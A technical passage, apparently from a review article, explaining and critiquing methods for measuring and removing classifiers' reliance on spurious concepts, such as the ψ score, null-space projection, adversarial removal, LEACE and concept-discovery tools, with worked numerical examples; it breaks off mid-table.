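In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove parts of the input. The vision transformers they study divide an image into 196 patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers. The researchers delete one token at a time from a correctly classified image and measure each token's influence as the drop in the probability of the correct class.

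Other methods cover part of an image with gray or black, and the classifier may respond to the covering. A transformer can process an input with fewer tokens, so Kang and colleagues can remove a patch without replacing it.

They use a box drawn around the object to define two measures:

A-TSI = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside the box

M-TSI = highest influence outside the box ÷ highest influence inside the box

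TSI stands for "token spuriosity index". A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object by that measure. A-TSI and M-TSI can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose the box contains 46 tokens, each with an influence of 0.01, and a watermark outside it covers two tokens with an influence of 0.10 each. If the other 148 tokens outside the box have no influence, A-TSI is only 0.13, because the watermark's influence is averaged over 150 tokens, but M-TSI is 10.

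Kang and colleagues applied the measures to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They found that training greatly affected how much a classifier relied on the surroundings, even when the architecture was the same. For some classes, several classifiers relied strongly on cues such as watermarks in many of the images.

Deleting one token at a time can miss a cue that covers a large area. If a lake fills 100 patches, the classifier can still detect water after losing any one of them, so each has little influence. The paper's formal analysis shows the same limitation, since a token's influence leaves out its interactions with other tokens. The box is also only a rough guide to what is spurious, because a dog's collar would fall inside it even though it isn't part of the dog.

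A similar limitation affects tests that remove whole pieces of text. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a language model a question with several pieces of information, then removes one piece at a time and checks whether the answer changes. The paper says this measures "dependence, not internal reliance", because the test counts information as having no influence if it supports an answer the model would give anyway.

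### Comparing the measures with ψ

ψ is still useful where no one can make a convincing edit. It is hard to say, for instance, how to change the race of a tweet's author while keeping everything else in the tweet the same. But labeled examples from both minority groups may already exist. Where a good edit is possible, Delta Prob or the causal concept effect can detect use that ψ misses.

| Measure | What it needs | What changes | Typical error |
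|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | Task and concept labels, and a clean classifier | The classifier, on the same minority examples | Misses use that never reverses an answer |
| Delta Prob | Exact edits of the concept | The concept in each input | Looks small when the classifier is very confident |
| Spurious score | A signal that someone can add | The signal, from absent to present | Misses effects too weak to move an input into class j |
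| Causal concept effect | Edited or generated inputs | The concept, with the effects averaged | Opposite effects cancel, and edits may alter other concepts |
| TCAV | Examples with and without the concept, and access to gradients | The representation, by a tiny step along a probe's direction | Inherits the probe's tilt and ignores the size of the effect |
| Gradient bias score | Misclassified images with class labels, and access to gradients | The representation, by a step that reduces the error | Can flag a legitimate feature that is hard to see |
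| A-TSI and M-TSI | A vision transformer and a box around each object | One patch of the image at a time | Misses cues spread over many patches |

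## What has the score shown about methods that remove a concept?

Developers who want a classifier to ignore a concept, such as the gender of a tweet's author, may try to delete the concept from the classifier's representation. Kumar and colleagues proposed ψ to check the results. They studied null-space removal, which edits the representations of a finished classifier, and adversarial removal, which changes how the encoder learns. Both methods use a probe to locate the concept, so the probe's errors can affect the removal.

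An ideal method would delete all of the concept and nothing else. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, call these goals completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes.) Selectivity is hard to check on an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows how much of its accuracy came from the concept. Kumar and colleagues therefore run removal methods on clean classifiers, which don't use the concept. Removal should leave a clean classifier's accuracy unchanged, and it certainly shouldn't make the classifier start using the concept.

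### Projecting out the probe's direction

Null-space removal is also known as INLP, for iterative null-space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and scales its weights to a length of 1, which gives a direction ŵ. The next step replaces every representation z with

z′ = z − (ŵ · z) ŵ

Projecting out a probe's direction subtracts the part of the representation z that lies along it, so the probe's total becomes 0 for every example. A new probe may still find the concept in what remains, so the researcher trains one, projects out its direction too, and repeats this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

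In the four-point example, the clean probe's direction is (0, 1). Projecting it out would set z_p to 0 and leave z_m alone, as intended. But the max-margin probe tilts towards the task feature, and projecting out its direction, (0.447, 0.894), gives

z_m′ = 0.8 z_m − 0.4 z_p

z_p′ = −0.4 z_m + 0.2 z_p

Suppose the main-task head is clean and outputs the sign of z_m. After the projection it receives z_m′, so it outputs the sign of 2 z_m − z_p. The removal has made a clean classifier use the concept. The table shows the effect on the four points and on one new input.

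| Original (z_m, z_p) | After projection | Head's total before | Head's total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| (−0.5, −1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 3), a new input | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 | −0.8 (wrong) |

The answer for the new input flips because its large concept feature now counts against its task feature. The points (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) have different correct answers but end up in the same place, so even a retrained head could not tell them apart.

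Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 generalizes the example. When the conditions for a tilted probe hold, the first projection mixes the task and concept features, and later projections can't undo this because projections are irreversible. In the extreme case where the probe relies only on task features, the projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched, though Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely. The theorem also shows that each projection shortens the representation as long as the new probe's direction isn't a combination of the earlier ones, so enough projections can reduce it to zero. In the four-point example, a second projection would do so.

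A probe without a tilt doesn't solve the problem if the labels are correlated. In the square example, where z_m and z_p are always +1 or −1, the max-margin probe has no tilt and the first step deletes only z_p. But at κ = 0.9, the sign of z_m still matches the concept for 90% of the examples, so the next probe does much better than chance and the procedure continues until it has deleted z_m as well.

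### Clean classifiers after null-space removal

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions in 2022 on MultiNLI and on their two collections of tweets and artificial text. They trained each classifier on data with a single value of the concept, froze it, and applied about 20 steps of null-space removal. They trained the probes on data with different values of κ.

On MultiNLI, with RoBERTa as the encoder, the clean classifier kept its accuracy only at κ = 0.5. For every κ above 0.5, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. On both collections of tweets, its accuracy was below 60% for the same values of κ. BERT gave similar results.

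The artificial text was meant to be an easy case because the representation contained enough information to predict both labels perfectly. Accuracy still fell to 50% at every κ, and faster at higher κ. Correlated labels can't explain the fall at κ = 0.5. A tilt like the one in the four-point example could, although 20 projections might also badly damage the representation without a tilt.

A developer could try to avoid this collapse by stopping as soon as the main task's accuracy drops. On the artificial text at κ = 0.8, accuracy dropped after six or seven steps. By then Delta Prob, the change in the classifier's predicted probability when the sentence gets longer or shorter, had reached about 25%. The developer would have turned a classifier that ignored length into one that used it. The probes' spuriousness scores, which measure how far they rely on task features, were close to 1 during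 the early steps, which supports the explanation that the projections were mixing the two kinds of features.

Keeping the head frozen may overstate the damage, because a new head could adapt to the altered representation. Kumar and colleagues therefore also retrained the head after every step. The losses were smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. On the artificial text at κ = 0.8, stopping early still gave a Delta Prob of about 10%.

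Contrary to one prediction, the representations on the real datasets became shorter with each step but didn't approach zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa and BERT also encode features unrelated to the concept, which the probes weren't trained to find. A classifier can lose all its accuracy on the main task while much of its representation remains.

### Training the encoder against a probe

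Adversarial removal trains the encoder, the head and a probe together. The probe's weights change to reduce its loss, L_p, while the encoder's weights change to reduce L_m − L_p, where L_m is the head's loss. This pushes the encoder towards representations that lower the head's loss and raise the probe's. In practice, programmers place a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. It passes the representation through unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

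Developers usually judge a removal method by how badly a probe predicts the concept afterwards. Theorem 3.3 shows why this can be misleading. It assumes a frozen representation with separate task and concept features, followed by a trainable linear layer. The classifier's head effectively uses a single number from that layer, and the probe tries to predict the concept from the same number. If the encoder had removed the concept, this number would depend only on the task features, z_m.

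Swapping the two features in the four-point example gives the points (1, 0.5), (3, −1), (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 1). The main-task label is the sign of z_m, and the concept label is the sign of z_p. The table compares two encoders.

| Number the encoder computes | Main-task accuracy | Probe accuracy | Main-task margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_m | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.894 z_m + 0.447 z_p | 100% | 50% | 1.118 |

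The probe has no constant term, so its prediction depends only on the sign of the number the encoder outputs. Both encoders give every point the correct sign for the main task, so the probe is equally accurate on both, even though only the second encoder uses the concept. The second encoder also has the wider margin, so max-margin training on the main task would select it.

The first part of the theorem proves that such a pair of encoders exists whenever the main-task version of the tilt lemma applies. But adversarial training uses the probe's loss, which can differ between the two encoders even when its accuracy doesn't. The second part therefore also assumes that the two labels agree on the examples closest to the clean classifier's boundary, and that the concept features of those examples predict the main-task label strongly enough. Under these assumptions, the encoder that uses the concept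 does better on the combined objective as well, so training would move away from the clean encoder. These assumptions are fairly restrictive, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of the concept would remain.

Elazar and Goldberg reported in 2018 that adversarial training left demographic information in the representations of tweets. ψ can test whether a classifier still uses that information. Kumar and colleagues tried adversarial strengths from 0.00001 to 2, chose the most effective one, and compared adversarial removal at that strength with ordinary training for 20 passes through the data.

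On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered ψ for every κ but left it well above zero. The probe's accuracy stopped falling near κ, the accuracy a probe can reach by copying the main-task answer, so a developer monitoring only the probe would have seen no sign that the classifier still used negation. On the tweets, adversarial removal didn't significantly reduce ψ.

The results on the artificial text were worse. Without label noise, both kinds of training gave a score of 0. When Kumar and colleagues randomly flipped 10% or 30% of the labels, ordinary training still gave 0, but adversarial removal produced classifiers that relied on sentence length. Heavier dropout reduced this reliance.

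They also ran adversarial removal starting from clean classifiers, trained at κ = 0.5. ψ rose soon after the adversarial phase began, on both MultiNLI and the artificial text. The MultiNLI result is hard to interpret because ordinary training on correlated MultiNLI data also raises ψ, so the new data could have caused the rise. The artificial text is better evidence against the method, since ordinary training on the same kind of data left ψ at 0.

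### Inferring use from lost accuracy

Researchers also use concept removal to find out what a model relies on, a method Elazar and colleagues call amnesic probing. If a model uses a property to do its task, deleting the property should make it perform worse. If deletion makes little difference, the property probably doesn't matter much. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method tests the model's behavior, and it doesn't require editing the input.

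Elazar and colleagues applied null-space removal to BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. Removing any directions might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict.

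| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
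| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for deleting random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance to word prediction (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but BERT's last layer does contain information about phrase boundaries that its word predictions don't seem to need.

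The result for dependencies is less convincing. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much harm as removing dependencies. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, both removals left accuracy at 4.67%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

Their second control checked whether the deletion had also removed correlated features. After the deletion, they gave the model the true label of the property and retrained its final part. If accuracy recovers, the property itself can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing dependency information had deleted something else as well.

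In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, clean classifiers that did not use the concept still lost accuracy after null-space removal, so amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that they used it. The random control wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the probe tends to find task features, and deleting those lowers accuracy more than deleting random directions. The second control could also fail. In the square example at κ = 0.9, a head given only the concept label would be right 90% of the time, so the recovery would look nearly complete even if the original classifier had ignored the concept.

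Elazar and colleagues themselves warned that their probes could rely on correlated features, and advised caution about causal conclusions. They also found that a lack of damage can be misleading, because deleting a property from one layer may not deprive the model of it. When they deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, apparently because those layers had recovered the information from what remained.

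### LEACE and smaller deletions

Null-space removal often needs dozens of steps, and each one can do damage. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced these steps with a single calculation. They prove that, for logistic loss or any other convex loss, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same with and without the concept.

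The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe's average total for a group depends only on the group's average representation. With a convex loss, varying the totals around that average can't reduce the expected loss. So if the two groups have the same average representation, the probe can't achieve a lower expected loss than it would by giving every example the same total.

LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps. It transforms the representations so that the variance is the same in every direction, projects out the direction in which the averages differ, and then reverses the first transformation. This changes the representations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that provides the guarantee. It removes at most one direction for a concept that is either present or absent.

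In the original four-point example, LEACE replaces z_m with 1.2 z_m + 0.15 z_p. The clean head's totals become 0.75 and −0.75, so all four answers remain correct. The head also gets the input (0.5, 3) right, with a total of 1.05, whereas null-space removal made it get that input wrong. LEACE does much less damage here than null-space removal, but the head is no longer entirely clean. Its rule is now the sign of 8 z_m + z_p, so it would get an input such as (0.1, −1) wrong.

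Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with both null-space removal and LEACE. After 20 iterations, null-space removal had deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and removed all the information available to a linear probe. The conclusions about BERT also changed, because null-space removal did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

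They also used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, a similar earlier method, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that uses only the frequency of each word or word piece. Removing random directions made no difference. LLaMA therefore seems to depend on part-of-speech information or something closely tied to it, but the measured effect varies greatly with the method. Even LEACE's figure may include damage to features that correlate with parts of speech.

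LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, so a network with nonlinear layers after the edit could still recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent this without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

### Why correlated labels remain a problem

Equal averages can be the wrong goal when the main task and the concept are correlated. In the square example at κ = 0.9, most inputs with a negation word are contradictions. Head A, which uses only z_m, therefore has an average total of 0.8 for inputs with negation and −0.8 for those without. LEACE has to remove this difference even though it is correct.

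For any linear head a z_m + b z_p, the average total is 0.8a + b with negation and −(0.8a + b) without it, so the two averages are equal only if b = −0.8a. LEACE changes head A's total to z_m − 0.8 z_p, which means that negation now counts as evidence against a contradiction in a head that was clean. All four answers are still correct and ψ is 0, but changing the negation feature now changes the predicted probability by 0.31. If the evidence for a contradiction were a little weaker, with z_m at 0.7, a negation word would make the answer wrong.

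Belrose and colleagues' test on short biographies shows a related limit. They predicted people's professions from BERT's representations and measured how much the share of correct answers differed between men and women. After LEACE removed gender, a typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they fitted a new head to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The classifier's errors can still differ between men and women even though no linear probe can learn to predict gender from the representation.

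*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, called SPLINCE in later papers, a method meant to protect the main task when a concept is removed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes how it differs from LEACE. Both methods remove the covariance between the representation and the concept, but SPLINCE has the extra constraint of preserving the covariance between the representation and the main-task label. On biographies and multilingual toxic-comment detection, SPLINCE tended to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better when the concept and main-task labels were strongly correlated.

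In the square example, however, the extra constraint changes only the scale. Head A's total becomes 2.78 (z_m − 0.8 z_p), which gives the same answers as LEACE. The method may help more in a larger representation, but preserving the covariance doesn't guarantee a low loss on the main task, and the paper leaves finding such a guarantee to future work.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, address the tilted probe more directly. They train two linear classifiers together, one for the concept and one for the main task, and require their directions to be perpendicular. This makes the concept classifier less able to use task features, because the task classifier relies on those directions. The method repeats the fit to find further directions and uses statistical tests to assign each to the task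 or the concept. These tests also change the stopping rule that made null-space removal delete z_m in the square. They report that the method identified and removed the spurious concept better than earlier methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

Perpendicular directions can still be the wrong ones. In the four-point example, the task direction (0.99, 0.12) and the concept direction (−0.12, 0.99) are perpendicular and classify every point correctly. The smaller of their two margins is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the clean pair. Training could therefore favor a pair that mixes the features, though its directions are off by only about 7 degrees, compared with 27 degrees for the ordinary max-margin probe. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that a real network's task and concept features may not lie in perpendicular directions.

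*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's global guarantee with another option, a constraint that applies separately within each class of the main task. Within one class of the square, the averages with and without a negation word differ only in z_p, so deleting the difference leaves head A unchanged. This requires labels for both the task and the concept, and enough minority examples to estimate the averages.

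After this deletion, a probe trained on the whole dataset could still predict negation with 90% accuracy from z_m. That matters only if the aim is to hide a concept, such as race, from anyone who obtains the representations. But LEACE might not hide it either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank examples by the concept after their averages have become equal. In the square at κ = 0.9, the sign of z_m − 0.8 z_p matches the concept for 90% of the examples, even though logistic training would never find this rule. (The guarantee from Ravfogel and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't apply because it also requires probes with only two levels of confidence to fail.)

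Hiding the concept completely would require the classifier's answers to be independent of the concept. If half of the examples have the concept and κ is 0.9, such a classifier can be right at most 60% of the time.

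## How far can a high or low score be trusted?

Kumar and colleagues checked ψ against Delta Prob on classifiers they had trained with adversarial removal, using artificial text in which they could change the concept exactly. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 (p = 0.0403). When they flipped 30%, it was 0.95 (p = 0.0033). Without label noise, both measures were 0 at every κ.

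### Six points from artificial text

These p-values imply that each correlation comes from only about six points. The usual test for a correlation r across n points computes

t = r √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

and converts t into a p-value. For r = 0.83, six points give a p-value of about 0.04, while five would give 0.08 and seven would give 0.02. The second result also fits six points. Each point is presumably the average result at one value of κ. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.98 for the first correlation and from 0.60 to 0.99 for the second.

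The points also differ in κ, and a stronger correlation in the training data tends to raise any measure of reliance, so ψ and Delta Prob could rise together even if ψ were crude. A harder test would be to train many classifiers at the same κ and check whether those with a higher ψ also have a higher Delta Prob. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the two measures on real data because they had no good way to change the concept there.

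### A disagreement on real tweets

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, measured Delta Prob on one of the same collections of tweets, using GPT-3 to change each tweet's race-specific wording. They reported group accuracies instead of ψ. But ψ falls as minority-group accuracy rises towards that of a fixed reference, so their results still show whether the two measures would have agreed.

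ψ and Delta Prob gave conflicting results for counterfactual data augmentation, a training method that adds edited tweets to the training data with their original labels to try to teach the classifier to ignore race. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy on the minority groups, but it also raised Delta Prob. A developer who looked only at ψ would have concluded that the classifier relied less on race, when it had become more sensitive to it.

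Accuracy on the majority groups rose too, so the extra tweets probably made the classifier better at judging sentiment in general. That would lower ψ even if the classifier used the concept as much as before. GPT-3 may have changed a tweet's tone along with its dialect, so Delta Prob may also be inaccurate here. But both classifiers were tested on the same edits, so bad edits don't easily explain why one classifier's predictions changed more.

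### Scores that follow overall accuracy

In *MPSelectTune* (2026), Nag, Das and colleagues used ψ to evaluate attempts to make large language models forget a concept. One task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography without using gender. The minority examples were biographies of people such as male nurses and female doctors. For the clean references, they gave the model worked examples about only men or only women. They computed ψ against each reference and kept the larger value.

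The table shows their results for LLaMA-2 7B. Gender accuracy is how often the model named the person's gender correctly when asked.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89.50% | 93.40% | 0.132 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.82% | 99.96% | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuning with flipped gender labels | 95.04% | 92.81% | 0.065 |
| ICUL, an earlier unlearning method | 84.36% | 83.64% | 0.185 |
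| SKU, an earlier unlearning method | 72.75% | 65.55% | 0.302 |
| MPTune, the first stage of the new method | 99.82% | 61.57% | 0.012 |
| MPSelectTune, both stages | 99.79% | 55.60% | 0.011 |

ψ can detect reliance on a concept only through a model's wrong answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could predict gender almost perfectly but had a ψ of only 0.019. It also predicted nearly every profession correctly, so the low score isn't clear evidence that the model encoded gender without using it.

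The scores in the table mostly follow the models' overall accuracy, although Nag and colleagues take the lower scores of their own method as evidence that it removes the spurious correlation. Across the seven rows, ψ has a correlation of 0.999 with the error rate for professions and −0.04 with gender accuracy. This pattern would arise if the references were nearly perfect in every row, because ψ would then be little more than the error rate on the minority examples. Any method that damaged the model would then seem to increase its reliance on gender. Publishing the references' accuracies next to the scores would show whether this happened.

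### A zero for a classifier that uses the concept

Other weaknesses follow from the formula for ψ. The examples here are hypothetical, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Head C, with a total of z_m + 0.5 z_p, uses negation but gets a ψ of 0 because it answers all four kinds of input correctly. That would change if the strength of the task evidence in the minority groups varied evenly from 0 to 1 instead of always being 1. Head A would still get every answer right, but head C would be wrong whenever the strength was below 0.5. With the same weights, head C's accuracy on those groups would fall to 50% and its ψ would rise to 0.5. A low ψ therefore applies only to test examples of similar difficulty.

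Paired edits can detect this kind of use because they measure changes in probability. In *UNMASK*, a language model rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern, such as a negation word, while keeping the relation between the sentences. A second model checks the result. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as used only if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label significantly, by more than 3 percentage points.

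Of ten patterns that correlated with labels in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. One of the patterns was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher in examples with this pattern, but neither model passed the test for using it.

In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect can overstate any one pattern's contribution.

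### Keeping the sign and separating the groups

Because ψ takes an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a classifier did better or worse than the reference. The simplest fix is to keep the sign of 1 − Acc_f(S_min) ÷ Acc*(S_min). If the clean accuracy, Acc*(S_min), is 0.90, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.81 scores 0.10 and one with an accuracy of 0.99 scores −0.10.

A negative score may mean that the reference is weak, or that a removal method has overcorrected. The head z_m − 0.8 z_p, which LEACE produced in the square example, treats negation as evidence against a contradiction. When the task evidence is noisy, this could make the head more accurate than a clean one in the minority groups, but it would then tend to be less accurate in the majority groups. Accuracy in the majority groups therefore helps to tell overcorrection from a weak reference.

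*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measures how much accuracy drops from images with strong spurious cues to images with weak ones. It uses the term "spurious feature collision" for cases where a cue for one class is an even stronger cue for another. If water suggested otters but suggested another animal more strongly, a classifier might recognize otters less well in water. The drop would then be negative, and taking its absolute value would make this look like ordinary reliance on water.

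The absolute value also gives clean classifiers a positive score on average, because it counts chance differences in either direction as reliance. If two classifiers both have a true accuracy of 0.90 and make their mistakes independently, the average ψ is about 0.03 with 200 minority examples and 0.08 with 20. Keeping the larger of two scores, as Nag and colleagues do, raises the average further. Researchers who repeat an experiment with several random seeds should average the signed values.

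Higher accuracy in one minority group can also cancel lower accuracy in the other. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the clean classifier gets 90% right in each. The tested classifier gets 98% right on contradictions without a negation word, but only 82% on non-contradictions with one. Its average is also 90%, so its ψ is 0. This could happen if the classifier favored the answer "contradiction" in general and favored it even more when a negation word was present.

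Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals the problem. Holstege and colleagues do this in one experiment, which raises the correlation between task and concept from 0.5 to 0.9. With ordinary training, accuracy in the two minority groups fell from about 83% to 70%, while accuracy in one of the majority groups rose from 84% to 89%. Reliance on the concept should produce this pattern, whereas a classifier that was simply worse would lose accuracy in every group. With their own removal method, accuracy in all four groups stayed between 81% and 85%.

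### A reference that is weak or not clean

Kumar and colleagues' usual reference is trained only on examples with one value of the concept, so if half of the examples have the concept, it gets half the data. Suppose this lowers its accuracy on S_min from 0.90 to 0.84. A tested classifier with an accuracy of 0.81 on S_min then gets a ψ of 0.04 instead of 0.10, so the weaker reference reduces the score by more than half. To check for this, a researcher can retrain the tested classifier on a random sample as small as the reference's training set and compare its accuracy on S_min with the reference's.

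The reference's output may also change when the concept takes a value absent from its training data. A concept that never varies in the training data can't help distinguish the labels, but training can still give it a weight by using it as a constant.

For example, suppose a head computes z_m + w z_p + b and trains only on pairs without a negation word, so z_p is always −1 and the constant part of the total is b − w. In MultiNLI, 70% of these pairs are non-contradictions, so training may make this constant negative, say −0.8. If b and w both start at 0, gradient descent changes them by equal and opposite amounts, so b becomes −0.4 and w becomes 0.4. When a negation word appears, z_p changes to +1 and the constant part becomes b + w = 0. This raises the total by 0.8, so the supposedly clean head treats the word as a sign of a contradiction.

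If the tested classifier has the same reliance, part of that reliance cancels out and ψ is too low. In this example, training the reference on equal numbers of contradictions and non-contradictions would remove the need for the negative constant.

Another option is the balanced reference, trained at κ = 0.5. Its training data include both values of the concept, but its boundary can still be tilted. The two kinds of reference have different weaknesses, so ψ is more credible if both give similar values. Paired edits can also test the reference directly.

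Other measures handle the reference differently. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a balanced test set and compares an edited classifier with two others: the original biased classifier and an "oracle" trained directly on the intended task. Improvement from the biased classifier's accuracy towards the oracle's is easier to interpret than a single ratio. *Out of Spuriousity* uses no reference and subtracts accuracy on a balanced test set from accuracy on the official one. But this gap can also appear because minority examples are hard for other reasons.

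### Concepts that nobody has named

ψ requires someone to name and label the concept first. Adebayo and colleagues found that common explanation methods do little to help a person who doesn't know what to look for. More recent methods search for candidates automatically.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that examines a classifier's weights. It uses an encoder such as CLIP, which represents images and words as lists of numbers in the same space. The weights for each class start as the representation of the class's name, for example "fire truck". As the classifier trains, the weights move towards whatever helps it recognize the class in the training images.

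To see where the weights have moved, BEE collects phrases from automatic captions of the training images. A language model removes phrases that are related to a class by definition. BEE then scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

score(k, c) = w_k · e_c − the smallest w_j · e_c for any class j

Here w_k is the list of weights for class k and e_c is the representation of the phrase. A high score means the weights for class k are much closer to e_c than the weights for some other class are. For fire trucks, the phrase "firemen" had a high score.

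Păduraru and colleagues tested three of these findings on a CLIP classifier for ImageNet. They used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal and 1,000 of the same animal with the suspected concept added.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct before | Correct after | Predictions of the suspected class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
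| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The firemen result is convincing because almost all the lost predictions went to "fire truck", though the pictures contained no truck. In the second row, accuracy fell by 89 points but "American lobster" gained only 37, so more than half the loss had some other cause. The added food may have made the dog smaller or less central. Adding an object that BEE had not flagged would have shown how much any extra object lowers accuracy.

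Weights can also be used when ψ can't be computed, for example when every waterbird in a dataset appears on water and every landbird on land, leaving no minority examples. Păduraru and colleagues created such a dataset from Waterbirds and penalized the classifier for placing BEE's concepts closer to one class than to the other. Worst-group accuracy on test images rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen concepts gave 46.6%, so most of the improvement came from BEE's choice of concepts. On CelebA, however, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

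BEE can find only concepts that appear in the captions, and it examines a linear classifier on top of an encoder that also processes text. *UNMASK*, from 2026, searches text instead. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether the classifier uses them. On a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, six of its ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. These six covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labeled, but missed "male" and "female". The method misses any shortcut that code can't express, such as a writing style.

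*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) changes an image until the classifier gives a different answer, then examines what changed. If only an irrelevant feature changed, the classifier was relying on that feature. This method doesn't need a list of suspected features, but someone must still judge which features are irrelevant.

### When is sensitivity a fault?

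The same judgment is necessary when BEE or *UNMASK* finds a concept. The supposedly spurious concepts that BEE linked to offensive comments included "hate" and "troll". A classifier that ignored these words might perform worse, because they can be part of what makes a comment offensive.

What a sensitivity score means also depends on how the edit changes the input. *UNMASK* applied its method to two collections of movie reviews and found sentiment words that correlated strongly with the labels. Removing these words while preserving the review's meaning had almost no effect on BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns the method could test counted as used. The edits replaced the words but kept the opinion, so the test shows that BERT didn't depend on that exact wording. BERT surely uses words that express an opinion, and an edit that reversed the opinion should have a large effect.

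Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma's method, AutoACER, allows for concepts that should affect the answer. It doesn't require a classifier to ignore every concept. Instead, it tries to make the concept's effect on the classifier match its effect on the true label. It first estimates

effect = P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(a = 0))

where y is the label and a is the concept. This is like the causal concept effect, but for the true label instead of the classifier's output. For race and the sentiment of a tweet, the effect should be 0. AutoACER then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

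penalty = R × average of [(f(x) − f(x′)) − effect]²

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, x′ is the same input with the concept changed, and R sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose adding a concept truly raises the probability of the label by 0.3. A classifier whose output rises by 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.04 R, while one that ignores the concept gets a penalty of 0.09 R.

The researchers prove that the true effect can be determined from data in two situations. In the first, people or a rule assign the label from the input alone, and it is possible to produce inputs with the concept changed. In the second, the data records every attribute that causes the label. The proof does not cover cases where an unrecorded attribute also affects the label. The method may also fail if the label causes the input, as when a disease changes how an X-ray looks.

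One experiment tested a case without the guarantee, using artificial text with a hidden cause. The table shows the estimates from one of the two methods.

| κ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
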